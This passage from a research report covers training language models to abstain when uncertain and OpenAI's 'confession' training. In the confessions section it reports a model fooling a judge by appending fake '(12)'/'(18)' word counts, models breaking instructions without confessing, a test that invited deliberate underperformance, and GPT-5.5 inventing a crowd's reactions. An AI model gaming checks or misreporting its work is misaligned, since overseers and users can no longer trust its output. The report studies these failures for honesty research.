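The conversion based on TriviaQA failed on PopQA because it produced scores that were too high for the more obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the software showed 29% of the answers, and too many of them were wrong. A conversion based on PopQA produced scores that were too low for TriviaQA, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still did better than inviting the models to abstain. A company that can't calibrate on questions like its users' should therefore use harder ones.

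A threshold applied by outside software doesn't make the model itself less likely to invent answers. Users may not mind, as long as they see fewer invented answers, but they lose this protection wherever they use the model without the software.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

Moon also tried to train the model to follow a threshold itself. The training used 2,276 trivia questions, each with an estimate of how likely OLMo 3 was to answer it correctly. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the example reply gave an answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold, and otherwise read "I don't know". When the prompt stated no threshold, or forbade abstention, the example reply always gave an answer.

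After this training, OLMo 3 answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. At thresholds it had not seen in training, it answered 17% at 0.3, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. It should have answered more at 0.3 than at 0.5, because the lower threshold requires less certainty. At 0.75, it declined about 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and that were estimated at above 75%. One likely reason is that only 3.3% of the training examples at 0.9 contained an answer, so the model learned little from them except to abstain.

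A harmless addition to the prompt then undid the training. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions answered at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to over 93%. The model could still have followed that instruction by replying "I don't know". Since the added line has no bearing on the answer, this fits the working test for disregard for truth very closely. The model had apparently learned to abstain in response to particular wording, rather than whenever its chance of being right was too low.

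The training also seems to have taught OLMo 3 more about which questions are generally hard than about which ones it could answer itself. A copy trained on another model's estimates was about as good at choosing which questions to answer as the copy trained on OLMo 3's own estimates.

Training at four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) worked better. OLMo 3 then became more cautious as the threshold rose, answering 64% of the questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also scored above zero at 0.4 and 0.6, thresholds it had not been trained on. But at 0.75 it still did no better than always abstaining, and asking for a short reply again made it answer 93% of the questions. Moon trained this version only once, and used 50% more examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

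Qwen2.5-7B did better even with two thresholds. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, its score rose from −0.05 to 0.09 points per question, and its own estimates worked better than another model's. Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly, so 29% of its examples at the 0.9 threshold contained an answer. This was also a single run, but it shows that not every model fails as OLMo 3 did.

### Admitting faults afterwards

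A model's answer may have to meet several goals, such as pleasing the user and following a format, and these can conflict with honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it gained by cheating and get more for admitting it.

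The reward model for confessions can also make mistakes. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty can still earn more reward because faults are easier to prove than to hide. If the reward model would accept a false denial half the time, the model being trained gets more reward on average by confessing, as long as the reward model accepts an honest confession more than half the time.

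OpenAI tested confession training with a judge that was bad at counting. It asked a model to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool the judge by adding "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

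In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to confess broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, not only of those in which the model misbehaved. If the model broke its instructions in a tenth of cases, it would have failed to confess in nearly half of those. Barak and colleagues give better evidence for the training. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions were significantly more likely to report this as a failure after training than before. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, but this was mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying why.

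When the model failed to confess, it usually hadn't recognized its mistake. Confessions can therefore expose a bluff like the barman's but not an honest mistake like the postman's. They also come too late for the person who asked, since the visitor still has the wrong date after the barman admits to the landlord that he made it up. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

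### What developers ask for and how far it carries over

OpenAI publishes how it intends its models to behave in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. In it, OpenAI says it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong, according to the 2025 post by Kalai and colleagues. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). A revision in October 2026 made honesty and transparency one of the five values that organize the document.

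These statements describe what OpenAI wants, and its models don't always match them. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the 2025 version, admitted ignorance less often than its peers on Artificial Analysis's test and invented a crowd's reactions whenever a form required them. A written rule affects a model only through the training that implements it, so the rule's effect in situations the training didn't include depends on how far that training carries over.

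Training models to admit ignorance seems to carry over fairly well to similar questions. Wei and colleagues trained Llama only on CRAG, but when it answered without documents to consult, its average rate of wrong answers across CRAG and three other sets of factual questions fell from 53% to 21%, while its rate of right answers fell by only one percentage point. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained on one set of medical questions showed the same kind of trade-off on another.

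The effect is weaker when the subject changes. Wei and colleagues count school mathematics as a success because wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, but the model abstained on only 2.7% of the problems. It declined about 18% of the problems it didn't solve, compared with 55% of the questions it didn't get right on CRAG. Abstention can transfer between subjects, since Shi and colleagues' models learned to decline factual questions by training on unanswerable mathematics problems. That training rewarded the models for recognizing that a problem had no answer, which may be a more general skill than knowing the limits of one's memory for facts.

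Researchers have tested changes of wording the least, although users and companies vary their wording all the time. Moon's result with the request for brevity is discouraging, but that model had learned by imitating examples, and reinforcement learning might produce a more reliable habit. Researchers could test this by asking models trained with these rewards to fill in a form with required fields, or to answer a physician who insists on a number, and counting how often they still admit that they don't know.
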